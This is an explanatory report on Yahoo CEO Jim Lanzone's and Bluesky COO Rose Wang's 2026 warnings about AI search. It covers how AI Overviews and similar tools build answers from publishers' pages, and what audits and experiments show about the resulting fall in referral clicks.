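# Jim Lanzone's and Rose Wang's warnings about AI search, publishers and Big Tech

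## What was said in New York, and the bargain between search engines and publishers

AI search is web search in which a program retrieves pages and writes an answer from them, whereas older search engines only list links. Examples include Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the links for some searches, and OpenAI's ChatGPT when it searches the web. The answers use material from publishers, meaning anyone whose business is putting original material on a website, from newspapers to one-person sites. Many publishers depend on referral traffic, the visits that begin with a click on another site, such as a search engine. A reader satisfied with the AI answer has no need to click, so the publisher supplies the material without receiving a visit.

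In October 2026 Jim Lanzone, the chief executive of Yahoo, which is itself in the search business, took up the publishers' complaint and called AI search an "existential issue" for them. On the same panel Rose Wang, the chief operating officer of the social network Bluesky, complained more broadly about the largest technology companies' hold over the internet.

### The panel at the Paley summit

Lanzone and Wang spoke at the Paley International Council Summit in New York, a meeting of media, technology and business executives that dates from 1995. The nonprofit Paley Center for Media (2026), which organises the summit, gave the 2026 meeting the theme "Power, Platforms, and Perspective" and scheduled it for 19 to 21 October. Their half-hour session, "The New Economics of Attention", was on the last morning. The programme, *Paley International Council Summit* (2026), lists them with Dennis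 Mathew, chairman and chief executive of the cable and broadband company Optimum, and the moderator, Seema Mody of the business channel CNBC. The organisers framed the session as a choice between open access and "closed ecosystems that control how information is found, shared, and monetized".

Katz (2026), in *Yahoo CEO Warns AI Poses 'Existential' Threat to Publishers*, reported for the entertainment trade site TheWrap that Lanzone described a decades-old arrangement in which publishers let search engines crawl their sites (copy their pages automatically) and the engines sent readers back. He said this "social contract" had held for "the first 27, 28 years of the internet". He must have meant the commercial web, since the internet is older. If the period ended in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, it began in 1994 or 1995, about when Yahoo did. If it ended in 2024, when Google brought AI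 Overviews to its American results page, it began in 1996 or 1997.

Several of Lanzone's other remarks are reported in *Yahoo CEO calls AI search an 'existential issue' for publishers* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). An AI writing tool drafted the article for The Media Copilot, a site about AI and journalism, and Abu-Fadel edited it. It links to Katz's report and may well be based on it, so the two are hardly independent sources. According to the article, Lanzone cited falls of 60% to 70% in publishers' traffic, said "You can't run a business that way", and called on AI companies to provide stronger links to the sources behind their answers.

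The 60% to 70% figure is his most striking claim and the hardest to use. He named no publishers and gave no period, as Abu-Fadel pointed out. He also left unclear whether he meant visits from search or all visits, and the two declines can differ widely. If a share *s* of a site's visits comes from search, those visits fall by a fraction *d*, and all other visits hold steady, the site's total falls by *s* × *d*. After a 65% fall in search visits, a newspaper that gets 40% of its visits from search loses 26% of its total, and a recipe site that gets 90% from search loses 58.5%.

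Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, found that total American traffic to top news sites fell 30%, from about 68 million visits in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. The starting point was a peak in the month of a presidential election. If Lanzone meant all visits, his publishers lost more than twice as large a share of their traffic as the leading news sites did over those 21 months. If he meant search visits alone, the figures are easier to reconcile, because a site that gets nearly half of its visits from search would lose about 30% of its total. He may also have meant smaller sites or a longer period. His number is best taken as a report that some publishers have suffered very badly, with no indication of how many.

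Lanzone knows the search business, having run the search engine Ask.com in the 2000s, but he also has a commercial interest in this dispute. Yahoo publishes its own news, finance and sport pages. At an advertising event in March 2026, he described Yahoo as "a top publisher" whose content other companies' answer engines take while sending little or no traffic back, according to AdExchanger's *Yahoo Says Its AI Isn’t Bad For Publishers* (2026). Yahoo also sells a rival product, Scout, which it launched in January 2026. Liedtke (2026), in *Yahoo CEO Jim Lanzone on ‘the white whale of turnarounds’*, described Scout as an answer engine that runs on AI, and Lanzone presents it as better for publishers than its competitors. In Search Engine Land's *Yahoo CEO*, he named AI Mode, Google's separate conversational search, as the biggest challenge to publishers. These interests don't make him wrong,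 but his warning about Google's treatment of publishers also promotes Yahoo.

Abu-Fadel noted that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT at OpenAI, also referred to an "existential threat" to publishers, in court documents that became public in September 2026. Turley has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the harm that products like his may do.

Wang's complaint went beyond search. She called the present state of the internet "technofeudalism", a term for the theory that dominant platforms make money more by charging rent for access than by competing in markets. In Abu-Fadel's account, she compared the platforms to landowners who collect value from the creators and developers working on their land, and argued that users should control more of their own identities and data. When asked about Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, she called them "monarchists".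 She agreed with Lanzone on one practical point, saying that companies in favour of an open internet should send traffic to one another.

### How the exchange worked

The arrangement that Lanzone called a social contract starts with a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically. It works through a list of known addresses, requesting each page much as a browser would, storing a copy, and adding any links it finds to the list. It may revisit a newspaper's front page many times a day, but a page that never changes only once every few months. Each request costs the publisher a little because its server has to send the page.

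The search engine builds an index from the copies. The core of the index is a table that lists, for each word, such as "tenancy" or "deposit", every stored page that contains it, so the engine doesn't have to read the whole collection for each query. When someone types a query, the engine finds the matching pages and ranks them, using signals such as how closely the text fits the query, how many other sites link to the page and how recent it is. The results page gives each one a title, an address and a snippet, which is a line or two of text from the page or a short description of it.

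A link's click-through rate is the share of its appearances that lead to a click. A click takes the reader from the search engine to the publisher's site. The browser usually passes along the name of the site the reader came from, so publishers can tell which visits came from search.

The publisher earns money only at this last step. Advertisers typically pay per thousand showings of an advertisement, so a visit is worth more when the reader opens more pages. A visitor may also subscribe, buy something through a link that earns the publisher a commission, or remember the site and return to it directly. Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025) singled out sites that depend on traffic-based advertising as the ones for which a loss of clicks would be catastrophic. Subscription publishers have some protection, but many of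 their future subscribers first arrive as casual visitors. For that reason, Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* counts lost subscriptions as well as lost advertising among the effects of AI answers.

In symbols, what a publisher earns from search over some period is

*R* = *N* × *c* × *v*

where *N* is the number of times its links appear in results, *c* is the click-through rate and *v* is the average earnings from one visit. Take a site whose links appear a million times in a month, with a click-through rate of 10% and earnings of three cents a visit (the numbers are only for illustration). It earns $3,000. If the click-through rate drops to 4%, it earns $1,200, a loss of 60%. The crawler still comes as often as before, the pages rank as high as before, and the publisher has spent just as much on writing them. A publisher could suffer the kind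 of fall that Lanzone spoke of, then, without any change in the quality of its work or in the engine's opinion of it.

Search engines made money from the exchange by selling advertisements on their results pages, which people visited because the links were good. Engines and publishers did not pay each other for ordinary listings. Publishers let the engines copy their pages and got visits in return, and people in publishing describe the arrangement in nearly the same terms as Lanzone does. A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of The New York Times, has described a model in which search engines sent readers to publishers' sites until generative AI cut that traffic short, The Media Leader reported.

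### Robots.txt, and why nobody could sue over the bargain

"Social contract" is a good phrase for this arrangement because it was never a legal contract. A publisher who put up a website in 1998 had no agreement with a search engine guaranteeing visits, a position in the rankings, or even a listing. If the search engine's ranking formula changed and the site lost half its readers overnight, the publisher had no contract to enforce.

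The nearest thing to a written term of the bargain was a small text file called robots.txt. In 1994 the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed that site owners use such a file to keep crawlers away from some or all of their pages, and put it at a fixed location where any crawler could find it. Each set of rules names a crawler, or uses an asterisk for all crawlers, and then lists the parts of the site that the crawler may or should not fetch. A compliant crawler requests the file before anything else and follows the rules that apply to it. If the file doesn't exist, the crawler treats the whole site as open.

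Publishers were part of the bargain by default and had to act to leave it. This suited both sides for a long time, because most site owners wanted search engines to find them and would have been annoyed at having to apply for inclusion.

Compliance with Koster's scheme was voluntary. It rested on common practice for 28 years before the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published a formal version in 2022. Even that version states that the rules are not a form of access authorisation. A crawler that ignores a robots.txt file can still fetch the pages unless the publisher blocks it by other means, such as having the server refuse its requests.

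The file's original format also gives publishers no way to state the terms they now argue about, which are what a company may do with a page once it has a copy and what the publisher should get for it. Publishers can only name crawlers and pages. A rule that lets a crawler in so its owner can list the page in search results is identical to one that lets it in so its owner can write an answer from the page. This gap did no harm while search engines did little more than list links, because everyone knew what the copy was for.

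Courts did give the custom some legal weight. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a Nevada lawyer sued Google for showing stored copies of stories from his website. He knew that a standard tag would have stopped Google from offering the copies, but chose not to use it. The federal district court ruled for Google, partly because it held that his silence amounted to an implied licence. A publisher's failure to object could therefore count as permission to copy, but the ruling did not oblige Google to send readers in return.

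Search engines and publishers kept to the bargain because each needed the other. Search engines had to send people to other sites to be useful, and publishers that blocked the crawlers would have disappeared from the results. Publishers still face that risk, at least with the largest engine, which limits what they can do about AI answers. Danielle Coffey, who leads the News/Media Alliance, a trade group for more than 2,000 outlets, told Michigan Public in July 2025 that Google offered "no meaningful way to opt out without disappearing from search entirely". Brookings makes the same complaint about AI engines more broadly, and adds that Google reportedly crawls far more pages for each visitor it sends than it once did, which would make the bargain worse for publishers.

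### What happened when Google News went away

Lanzone assumes that the old exchange benefited publishers, but they did not always think so. For much of the 2000s and 2010s, many accused Google of profiting from their headlines, and in several countries they lobbied for laws to make it pay. They objected mostly to news aggregators, which gather headlines and snippets from many outlets in one place, and to Google News in particular.

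In theory, an aggregator can raise or lower a publisher's traffic. It shows stories to people who would not have found them otherwise, which economists call a market expansion effect. But some people read only the aggregator's headlines when they would otherwise have visited a newspaper's front page, which is a substitution effect. Finding out which effect is larger requires removing the aggregator, and Spain did this by accident. In 2014 its parliament changed the copyright law so that aggregators would owe a fee for showing snippets, which publishers could not waive. Google closed the Spanish edition of Google News that December, shortly before the law took effect. Ordinary Google search continued as before.

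Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil, in their 2020 article *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, measured how the closure affected Spanish news outlets. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in daily visits to the outlets with the change over the same period at sites the closure did not affect, to filter out seasonal swings and general trends. Visits fell by 8% to 14%, with larger losses at outlets that had fewer visits to begin with and at those with fewer readers abroad. They also found signs that advertising revenue fell.

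Calzada and Gil also studied Germany, where Google began in October 2014 to require publishers' consent to show their snippets free of charge. They found no significant change in visits across all the outlets that withheld consent, but visits to the outlets of Axel Springer, one of the country's largest publishers, fell by 8%. Axel Springer consented after about two weeks and announced that, for the sites concerned, visits from Google search had dropped by about 40% and visits from Google News by about 80%. Those figures are consistent with the 8% because they cover only visits from Google, while Calzada and Gil counted visits from all sources. Anyone who heard only the company's figures would have greatly overestimated the loss in its total audience, and Lanzone's 60% to 70% could be misread in the same way.

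*The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, a 2021 working paper by Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jeno Pal, tracked individuals' browsing to study how the closure of Google News in Spain affected readers. It compared people who had used Google News with similar people who had not. After the closure, the Google News users read about 20% less news overall. Part of that drop was the loss of Google News's own pages, but their page views at other news sites also fell by about 10%. Small publishers lost this traffic, while large ones saw no significant change in overall traffic. Readers replaced only some of the news they had lost, and read less breaking news, hard news and news on subjects that their favourite outlets covered poorly.

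This helps explain why big and small publishers wanted different things. A famous newspaper has readers who type in its address, but a small outlet needs someone to direct readers to it, and the aggregator had been doing that for free.

An earlier case is more surprising and perhaps more relevant to AI search. Around the start of 2010, Google News stopped carrying stories from the Associated Press, the American news agency, for some weeks because of a dispute over terms. Google had been hosting those stories in full under a licence, so people could read them without leaving its pages. In *Content Aggregation by Platforms* (2017), Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker compared what people did after visiting Google News with what they did after visiting Yahoo News, which kept the agency's stories throughout. Fewer of Google's readers went on to other news sites while the stories were gone, even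 though they could no longer read them on Google. Chiou and Tucker concluded that seeing a story on the aggregator had prompted people to look for more about it elsewhere.

So publishing a complete text on the platform's own page doesn't necessarily stop readers from clicking through to other sites, which lends some support to the view that AI answers may make people want to read more. That support is limited, because the extra visits went to news sites in general, and a publisher whose article has satisfied the reader gains little from a click on someone else's. A news story also tends to leave more questions open than the answer to "how long to boil an egg".

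### A list of links and an answer

All of these studies concern Google News, a headline service that accounted for a modest part of publishers' traffic, and none measured ordinary web search or AI search. They do show that a site which copies bits of publishers' work can leave those publishers better off, provided the copied part makes people want the rest. A headline and two lines of a court report will do that for anyone who cares about the case. An AI answer, by contrast, is meant to contain what the person wanted to know, with links beneath it for checking or further reading. In the economists' terms, substitution increases as the platform shows more complete information, but market expansion does not obviously increase with it.

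The difference is one of degree, and it began before chatbots. Google displayed the weather, sports scores and short extracts from web pages at the top of its results well before it added summaries written by language models, and "zero-click" searches, which end without a visit to any website, were already common. The change was therefore more gradual than Lanzone's account of 27 or 28 good years followed by a rupture. A written answer is also a poor substitute for the page itself when someone is looking for a particular columnist, a long investigation or a shop.

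The older evidence also concerns a different question from the one AI search raises. Calzada and Gil, and Athey and her colleagues, compared how publishers did with and without Google News, and found that publishers did better with it. But AI answers were mostly added to, or replaced, a list of links that was already sending publishers readers. What matters to a publisher is therefore how the visits it gets from the answer compare with the visits it would have had from the list. A defender of AI search can say with some justice that it too sends publishers readers they would not otherwise have had, but it can do that and still leave them with far fewer visits than the list would have.

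A traditional search engine sent readers to publishers just by doing its job, because its product was links. A company that sells answers can do its job well and send hardly anyone onward, so any return to the publisher, whether in visits or in money, has to come from a separate decision. Lanzone argues that AI companies should make that decision out of self-interest, since there will be nothing to build "great answers" from, he told Search Engine Land, if publishers are not healthy. That is true of the companies taken together, but the incentive is weaker for any one of them. A company that sends its users away bears the whole loss itself, while its competitors can draw on the surviving publishers' pages just as freely as it can.

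## How an AI search engine turns web pages into an answer

Like older search engines, an AI search engine depends on a crawler, an index and a ranking system. It adds a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to produce new text one small piece at a time. The engine gives the model some of the material it has found, and the model writes an answer from that material. Following one question through Google's system helps show what a publisher contributes at each stage and what it can get back.

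### From the question to the answer

In its guide for site owners, Google gives the example of someone who asks "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". The model may turn this into several narrower searches, such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals", and run them at the same time. Google calls this query fan-out. According to Search Engine Journal, Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, said on a podcast that both AI Overviews and AI Mode work this way. This changes publishers' prospects even before the system takes anything from them, because a gardener who typed those searches one after another would have seen a new page of links each time, but now sees a single answer.

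Next the system looks for pages. Modern search engines match meanings as well as words, commonly by converting each passage and query into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts about similar things get similar numbers, so a page on killing dandelions can match a query about weeds. For an AI Overview, Google starts with the ranked results for the original query, checks that they are relevant, and passes snippets from them to the model. It may then add pages from the related searches. These details come from a Google document that *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quoted in November. A page qualifies only if Google has indexed it and is allowed to show a snippet of it, and if its owner has not withdrawn the site from AI answers.

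The publisher usually can't detect this step in its own records, because the system reads a stored copy. If the system fetches the page live instead, the publisher's server sends it to a program that doesn't view ads or buy subscriptions. However, in June 2026 Google began giving a group of British site owners counts of how often their pages appeared in AI answers, according to its *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation* (Schwartz, 2026) notes that by December the reports also covered clicks and click-through rates. A publisher can use these figures to estimate what the answers are worth to it, but the figures don't bring in revenue.

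The system then puts the question and the retrieved passages in front of the model, which is what engineers mean by grounding. The model writes by repeatedly estimating

*P*(next word | question, passages, answer so far)

which is the probability of each possible next word, given everything to the right of the bar. (Strictly, models work with pieces of words.) Without the passages, the model would have to rely on what it learned in training, which may be wrong or out of date. With them, words that agree with the passages become more likely. They do not become certain, though, and a grounded answer can still include a statement that none of the passages supports. This is also the step at which the publisher gives up the most, because the model restates the page's facts or advice in new words.

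Finally, the system attaches sources. Google links to pages that support the answer, weighing their relevance and quality against the need for a clear layout and a variety of sites. A page could therefore contribute to an answer without getting a visible link. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) includes a diagram of the whole process, with solid arrows for the query, the retrieval and the answer, and a dashed arrow for the reader's visit to a source, because only the visit is optional.

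### Training, indexing and fetching

AI companies use web pages for training as well as search, and a publisher may feel quite differently about each use. In training, a company uses the text to adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting similar text. The model contains no reliable record of what came from which page, so training by itself sends no visitors to the publisher. Indexing, as in ordinary search, keeps the page available for many later questions, with a link. Live fetching requests the page in response to one user's question and uses it for that user's reply.

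Most large AI companies have a separate program for each purpose. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, sorts these programs roughly by purpose in its *Bot reference*. The table adds Google, whose arrangement is different.

| Company | Training | Search index | One user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
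| Perplexity | None listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |
| Google | No separate crawler; publishers can use the Google-Extended setting to refuse some uses | Googlebot | Several fetchers, including Google-Agent |

OpenAI lets publishers decide about training and search separately. A newspaper can allow OAI-SearchBot, so that ChatGPT can cite it, and block GPTBot, the training crawler. If it allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so a publisher can't always tell from a crawler's name how a page will be used. ChatGPT-User is harder to control. OpenAI says robots.txt rules "may not apply" to it because a person starts each request. Until December 2025, OpenAI listed ChatGPT-User among the programs covered by robots.txt, PPC Land reported.

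Google divides its controls differently. Googlebot collects pages for Search, which includes AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google-Extended is a name that publishers can write in robots.txt to keep their pages from training Gemini, Google's family of models, and from grounding answers in the Gemini app and in a Google service for developers. No crawler uses that name. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Explaining Google-Extended* that it has no effect on AI Overviews or AI Mode. A publisher could easily set it and wrongly believe that its pages were excluded from all of Google's AI answers.

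Google-Extended thus ties one kind of training to one kind of answering. Google blurs the distinction further in its guide for site owners, where it writes that the AI models in Search use crawlable pages "to learn patterns" as well as to ground their responses. A shared robots.txt signal against training, which Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to support in October 2026, will also cover grounding in Google's Gemini, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*.

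Live fetching is also expanding from reading pages to acting on them. Google-Agent, which Google introduced in March 2026, serves AI agents that navigate websites and carry out tasks for a user, according to Google's *Changelog*.

### Where the answer sits

The results page still lists organic (unpaid) links below an AI Overview. Google shows the overview's sources as small icons in the text, groups of cards, or a row of links that expands to show site names and headlines.

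AI Mode displays its sources in similar ways, but the answer replaces the ordinary list of links as the main result, and the user continues by asking another question. In June 2026, Google said AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had more than one billion.

ChatGPT searches the web for some requests and answers others from what the model learned in training. When it searches, its answer includes links beside the statements they support. When OpenAI launched the feature in October 2024, users could also press a button below the answer to open a list of sources. OpenAI said in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, counting only requests that triggered a web search. Shi and colleagues cite this claim but caution that the Google figure behind it has no stated source.

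These layouts matter most to the publishers that an answer leaves out. If an AI Overview doesn't cite a page, the page may still rank second in the search results below the overview. A ChatGPT conversation has no such list, so the reader may never learn that the page exists.

### An audit of AI Overviews

Google doesn't publish the exact rules that decide when an overview appears, so outsiders have to measure it. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) did this on a large scale in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, which they released in May and presented in its final version at a conference in October. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, their software collected searches trending in the United States in 19 subject categories. It entered them into Google from servers in Virginia, using a fresh browser each time so that earlier searches could not influence the results. For each overview, it saved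 the text, the cited pages and the other links on the first page of results.

Of 55,393 searches, 7,583 (13.7%) produced an overview. The typical overview cited eight pages. YouTube received the most citations (5.5% of the total), followed by Wikipedia (4.4%), Facebook, Instagram and *USA Today*. The 100 most-cited sites received 57% of citations, while the top 100 sites in the ordinary results received 72% of the links. More than half of the cited sites appeared only once in the 40 days. At least half of the cited pages carried display advertising, so their owners earn money when people visit.

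Nearly 30% of the sites cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. Xu and colleagues infer that Google selects sources for overviews by a different mechanism from its ordinary ranking, which they think conflicts with the company's claim that the two are closely integrated. Query fan-out could explain much of the gap without contradicting that claim. A page that ranks first for "remove weeds without chemicals" may rank fortieth for the original question about the lawn, and the overview can still cite it. That gives a small specialist site a link it would not otherwise have had. But a site that did reach the first page may appear below an answer that Google built from other people's work.

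Xu and colleagues also compared the sources' credibility, using ratings of news sites from 0 to 1. The overviews' sources averaged 0.73 and the first-page links 0.61. Much of that gap comes from social media and video platforms, which supplied half of the first-page links but only 14% of the overviews' citations. The top three ordinary links alone scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources. People mostly click near the top of the page, so the overviews' sources are probably no better than the ones readers would have chosen.

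### How well the cited pages support the answer

Xu and colleagues tested the answers against their sources by having a language model break the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the text of the cited pages. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims. For 7.0%, none of the cited pages mentioned the point, and for 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages contradicted one another. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts, and their final judgment matched 98.

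The 11% rate of claims without proper support probably overstates Google's errors. The software didn't read cited pages on social media and video platforms. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts were also hard to check because the cited pages had often changed by the time the software saved them. But the test was lenient in one way, because a claim passed if any of the cited pages supported it, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page. Someone who checks an overview by clicking the nearest link may find less support than the 89% implies.

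An overview can also be wrong when a source supports it, because the source itself can be wrong. The Decoder reported on another 2026 test, which found overviews correct about nine times in ten. The test used SimpleQA, an OpenAI collection of short factual questions. According to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), Google objected that the collection is known to contain errors, that one AI had graded another, and that the questions don't resemble real searches. The last objection is fair against any single accuracy figure, and it also applies to any single figure for how often overviews appear.

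### Why estimates of their frequency differ

The 13.7% figure comes from trending searches, which are an unusual mixture. Just over half were about sport, and 41% were only two words long. Two-word searches produced an overview 3.4% of the time, compared with 58% for searches of six words or more.

The form of the search made an even bigger difference. Searches that began with a question word such as "how" or "is" produced an overview in 64.7% of cases, and all others in 9.5%. If questions make up a share *q* of a sample, the overall rate is

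64.7% × *q* + 9.5% × (1 − *q*)

Only 7.6% of the searches in the audit were questions (*q*), which gives the 13.7%. If a third had been questions, with the same rates for each type, the result would have been about 28%. Two careful studies could therefore get results that differ by a factor of two even if Google behaved identically in both.

Other estimates fit this pattern. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found an AI summary on 18% of their Google searches. These were searches people really made, but the data is from a year earlier. The marketing software company Semrush checked a list of more than ten million search phrases during 2025. The share that produced an AI summary rose from about 6.5% in January to nearly 25% in July, then fell to below 16% in November. Semrush's list counts a rare phrase as heavily as one that millions of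 people type. The swings suggest Google kept adjusting the feature.

Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, a 2026 safety assessment by an American children's advocacy group, reports that AI appears at the top of most American searches. At the audit's rates, that would require nearly three-quarters of all searches to be questions. Long searches that aren't phrased as questions would lower that requirement somewhat, and Google may have made overviews more common since April. It updated the Gemini model behind Search in November. Still, the measurements here suggest that overviews appear on a minority of all searches and on most questions.

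Publishers' exposure to overviews therefore varies by subject, and a gardening site is likely to face them far more often than a site that covers Congress. In the audit, overviews appeared on 46% of searches about hobbies and leisure and 40% of those about science, but on only 7.5% of those about politics. The low rate for politics is consistent with Google's statement in 2024, reported by 9to5Google, that it aimed not to show overviews for hard news.

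### Two questions about one film

If someone asks Google who won the 2026 Oscar for best original screenplay, one search is enough because hundreds of news sites carry the result. The model needs only a single line from any of them to generate the answer, which is Ryan Coogler for *Sinners*. The overview may link to a newspaper that paid a reporter to cover the ceremony, but the reader already has the answer and hardly any reason to follow the link.

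If someone asks why *Sinners* won, the system might search for reviews, interviews with voters and articles about the rival films, and the model would compress them into a few paragraphs. In the audit, the average overview made about 13 claims and cited about eight pages, or fewer than two claims for each page. A critic's long essay on the screenplay might be reduced to the statement that reviewers admired its use of blues music. Readers would need to open the essay only if they wanted to know how the critic reached that view or whether the argument is any good.

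Shi and colleagues describe the difference as whether the answer can meet the user's need or only the website can. Google similarly recommends that publishers produce "non-commodity" content, and contrasts a list of seven tips for first-time home buyers with a first-hand account of buying a house without an inspection and then looking inside the sewer line. The advice is sensible but limited, because publishing original work doesn't prevent an AI answer from appearing above it. In the audit, searches beginning with "who" produced an overview 48% of the time, compared with 73% for those beginning with "why". The critic's essay has more to offer someone who has read the summary than the list of winners does, but it is also more likely to appear below one.

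## What happens to clicks when an AI answer appears

The best evidence that AI Overviews reduce clicks to websites comes from an experiment that used software to hide the overviews. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) found that overviews reduced organic clicks per search by 38%, from 0.61 when they were hidden to 0.38 when they appeared. Those figures come from an April draft, and the reduction was 39.8% in a June revision.

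Saharsh Agarwal, of the Indian School of Business, and Ananya Sen, of Carnegie Mellon University, decided at random who would see overviews. Comparing searches that have overviews with searches that don't could not have shown how overviews affect clicks. Overviews are more common on questions, and someone with a quick question might click less often than someone looking for a shop even if overviews didn't exist.

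### How the experiment worked

Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only desktop browser. Each installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it deleted every overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode.

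When the extension hid an overview, it still recorded that Google had produced one. This let Agarwal and Sen compare the two main groups on the same kind of search, the 42% or so for which Google produced an overview. The April draft gives these averages for them:

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no organic click | 72% | 54% |
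| Clicks per search to other Google pages | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Clicks per search on ads | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Overviews thus raised the number of zero-click searches by a third. The organic clicks include those on links inside the overview, so the figure of 0.38 already accounts for them. In an article for the website ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen put these at only about 8% of all clicks.

Two checks make the result more convincing. When Google produced no overview, the extension had nothing to remove, so the two groups should have behaved alike. They made 0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search, a difference small enough to be chance. Afterwards, more than 95% of people in both groups said they had noticed no change in Google or weren't sure, so they are unlikely to have changed their behaviour to suit the experiment.

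Google earns its money from ads, so it would lose money too if overviews took clicks away from advertisers. The experiment found no sign of a drop in ad clicks, but people clicked on ads so rarely that it could have missed a moderate change.

### Which clicks disappear

More than 80% of the overviews appeared at the top of the page, above every organic result, and these accounted for nearly all of the effect. With an overview at the top, people made 0.32 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.60 when the extension hid it. When the overview appeared lower down, they made 0.68 with it visible and 0.69 with it hidden. Moving an overview down the page might not restore the clicks, because Google chooses the position and may put overviews lower on searches where people were going to click anyway.

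The website in first place lost the most. Its clicks fell by nearly half, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search, when an overview appeared above it. That drop is between two estimates from Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software. According to PPC Land, Ahrefs estimated in April 2025 that overviews reduced clicks on top-ranking pages by 34.5%, and raised the figure to 58% in February 2026. Ahrefs had no control group, so other changes in searching could have affected its numbers.

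The June revision also divides the searches by purpose. About 71% were informational, meaning the person wanted to find something out, and an overview removed about 0.26 clicks per informational search. Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect on searches for a particular website or searches by people who meant to buy or do something, though they had fewer of both to study. The effect was larger among people over 37 and among those who said they were comfortable using AI tools.

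### From one search to all searches

A 40% cut on searches with overviews is a much smaller cut in Google's total traffic to websites. Suppose overviews appear on a share *p* of searches. On those searches, people would make *a* clicks each without the overview and make *b* with it, while on all other searches they make *m*. The share of all organic clicks that overviews remove is then

*p*(*a* − *b*) / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*m*]

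With the experiment's values (*p* = 0.42, *a* = 0.61, *b* = 0.38 and *m* = 0.63), the result is about 16%. This is close to the 15% difference in organic clicks per person over the two weeks, when people who saw overviews made about 51 each and people who didn't made about 60.

If overviews appeared on only 13.7% of searches, as in Xu and colleagues' audit of trending searches, the loss would be about 5%. A site that relies on how-to questions could lose far more than average, while a site people look up by name could lose very little.

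Overviews are also appearing on a growing share of searches. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, cites an estimate by the traffic-measurement company Similarweb that they appeared on 43% of American searches by mid-2026, up from 15% a year earlier. Search Engine Journal reported that Ahrefs found them on 61.3% of searches for brand names in July 2026 and 73.3% in September. People who search for a brand name often want that brand's own website, and the experiment found no clear effect on that kind of search. The newest overviews may therefore each take fewer clicks from websites than earlier ones did.

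### AI Mode, and the limits of the sample

People whom the extension sent to AI Mode clicked even less, making 0.36 organic clicks per search. People who used Google as usual made 0.52 across searches with and without overviews. Agarwal and Sen counted each AI Mode conversation as one search, however many questions it contained, so the gap per question is probably wider.

The researchers call this result exploratory, with good reason. Many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left. Those who stayed rated their satisfaction with search at about 2.9 out of 5, compared with about 4 in the other groups. But the extension forced them to use AI Mode for every search, even when they only wanted to reach a particular website. People who choose AI Mode for a suitable question may like it better.

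The main result has limits too. Fewer than a third of the 3,710 people who began the screening survey ended up in the experiment. Participants were people who take paid surveys and were willing to let researchers record their browsing. The extension didn't run on phones, where an overview takes up more of the screen and may show no sources until the user taps for more. Two weeks is also too short to show whether people's habits change, such as whether they start asking Google things they would once have looked up elsewhere. These limits give little reason to doubt that overviews reduce clicks, but the exact percentage could differ for the general public.

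### A second experiment and an earlier survey

In August 2026, Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason, Yakov Bart, Christo Wilson and Danaé Metaxa published a second randomised experiment, *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*. The title also describes Agarwal and Sen's findings. According to Liu, both experiments found that overviews cut clicks by about 40% on the searches where they appear. Because two separate teams found this, a quirk in one team's software or sample is unlikely to explain it.

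The Pew Research Center had found a similar pattern among 900 Americans whose browsing it tracked in March 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that they clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to Google results pages without an AI overview and 8% of visits to pages with one, a relative difference of 47%. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

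These percentages are much lower than the click rates in the experiment, partly because Pew counted only the next page a person opened. The relative fall is the better comparison, and it is close to the fall in the experiment.

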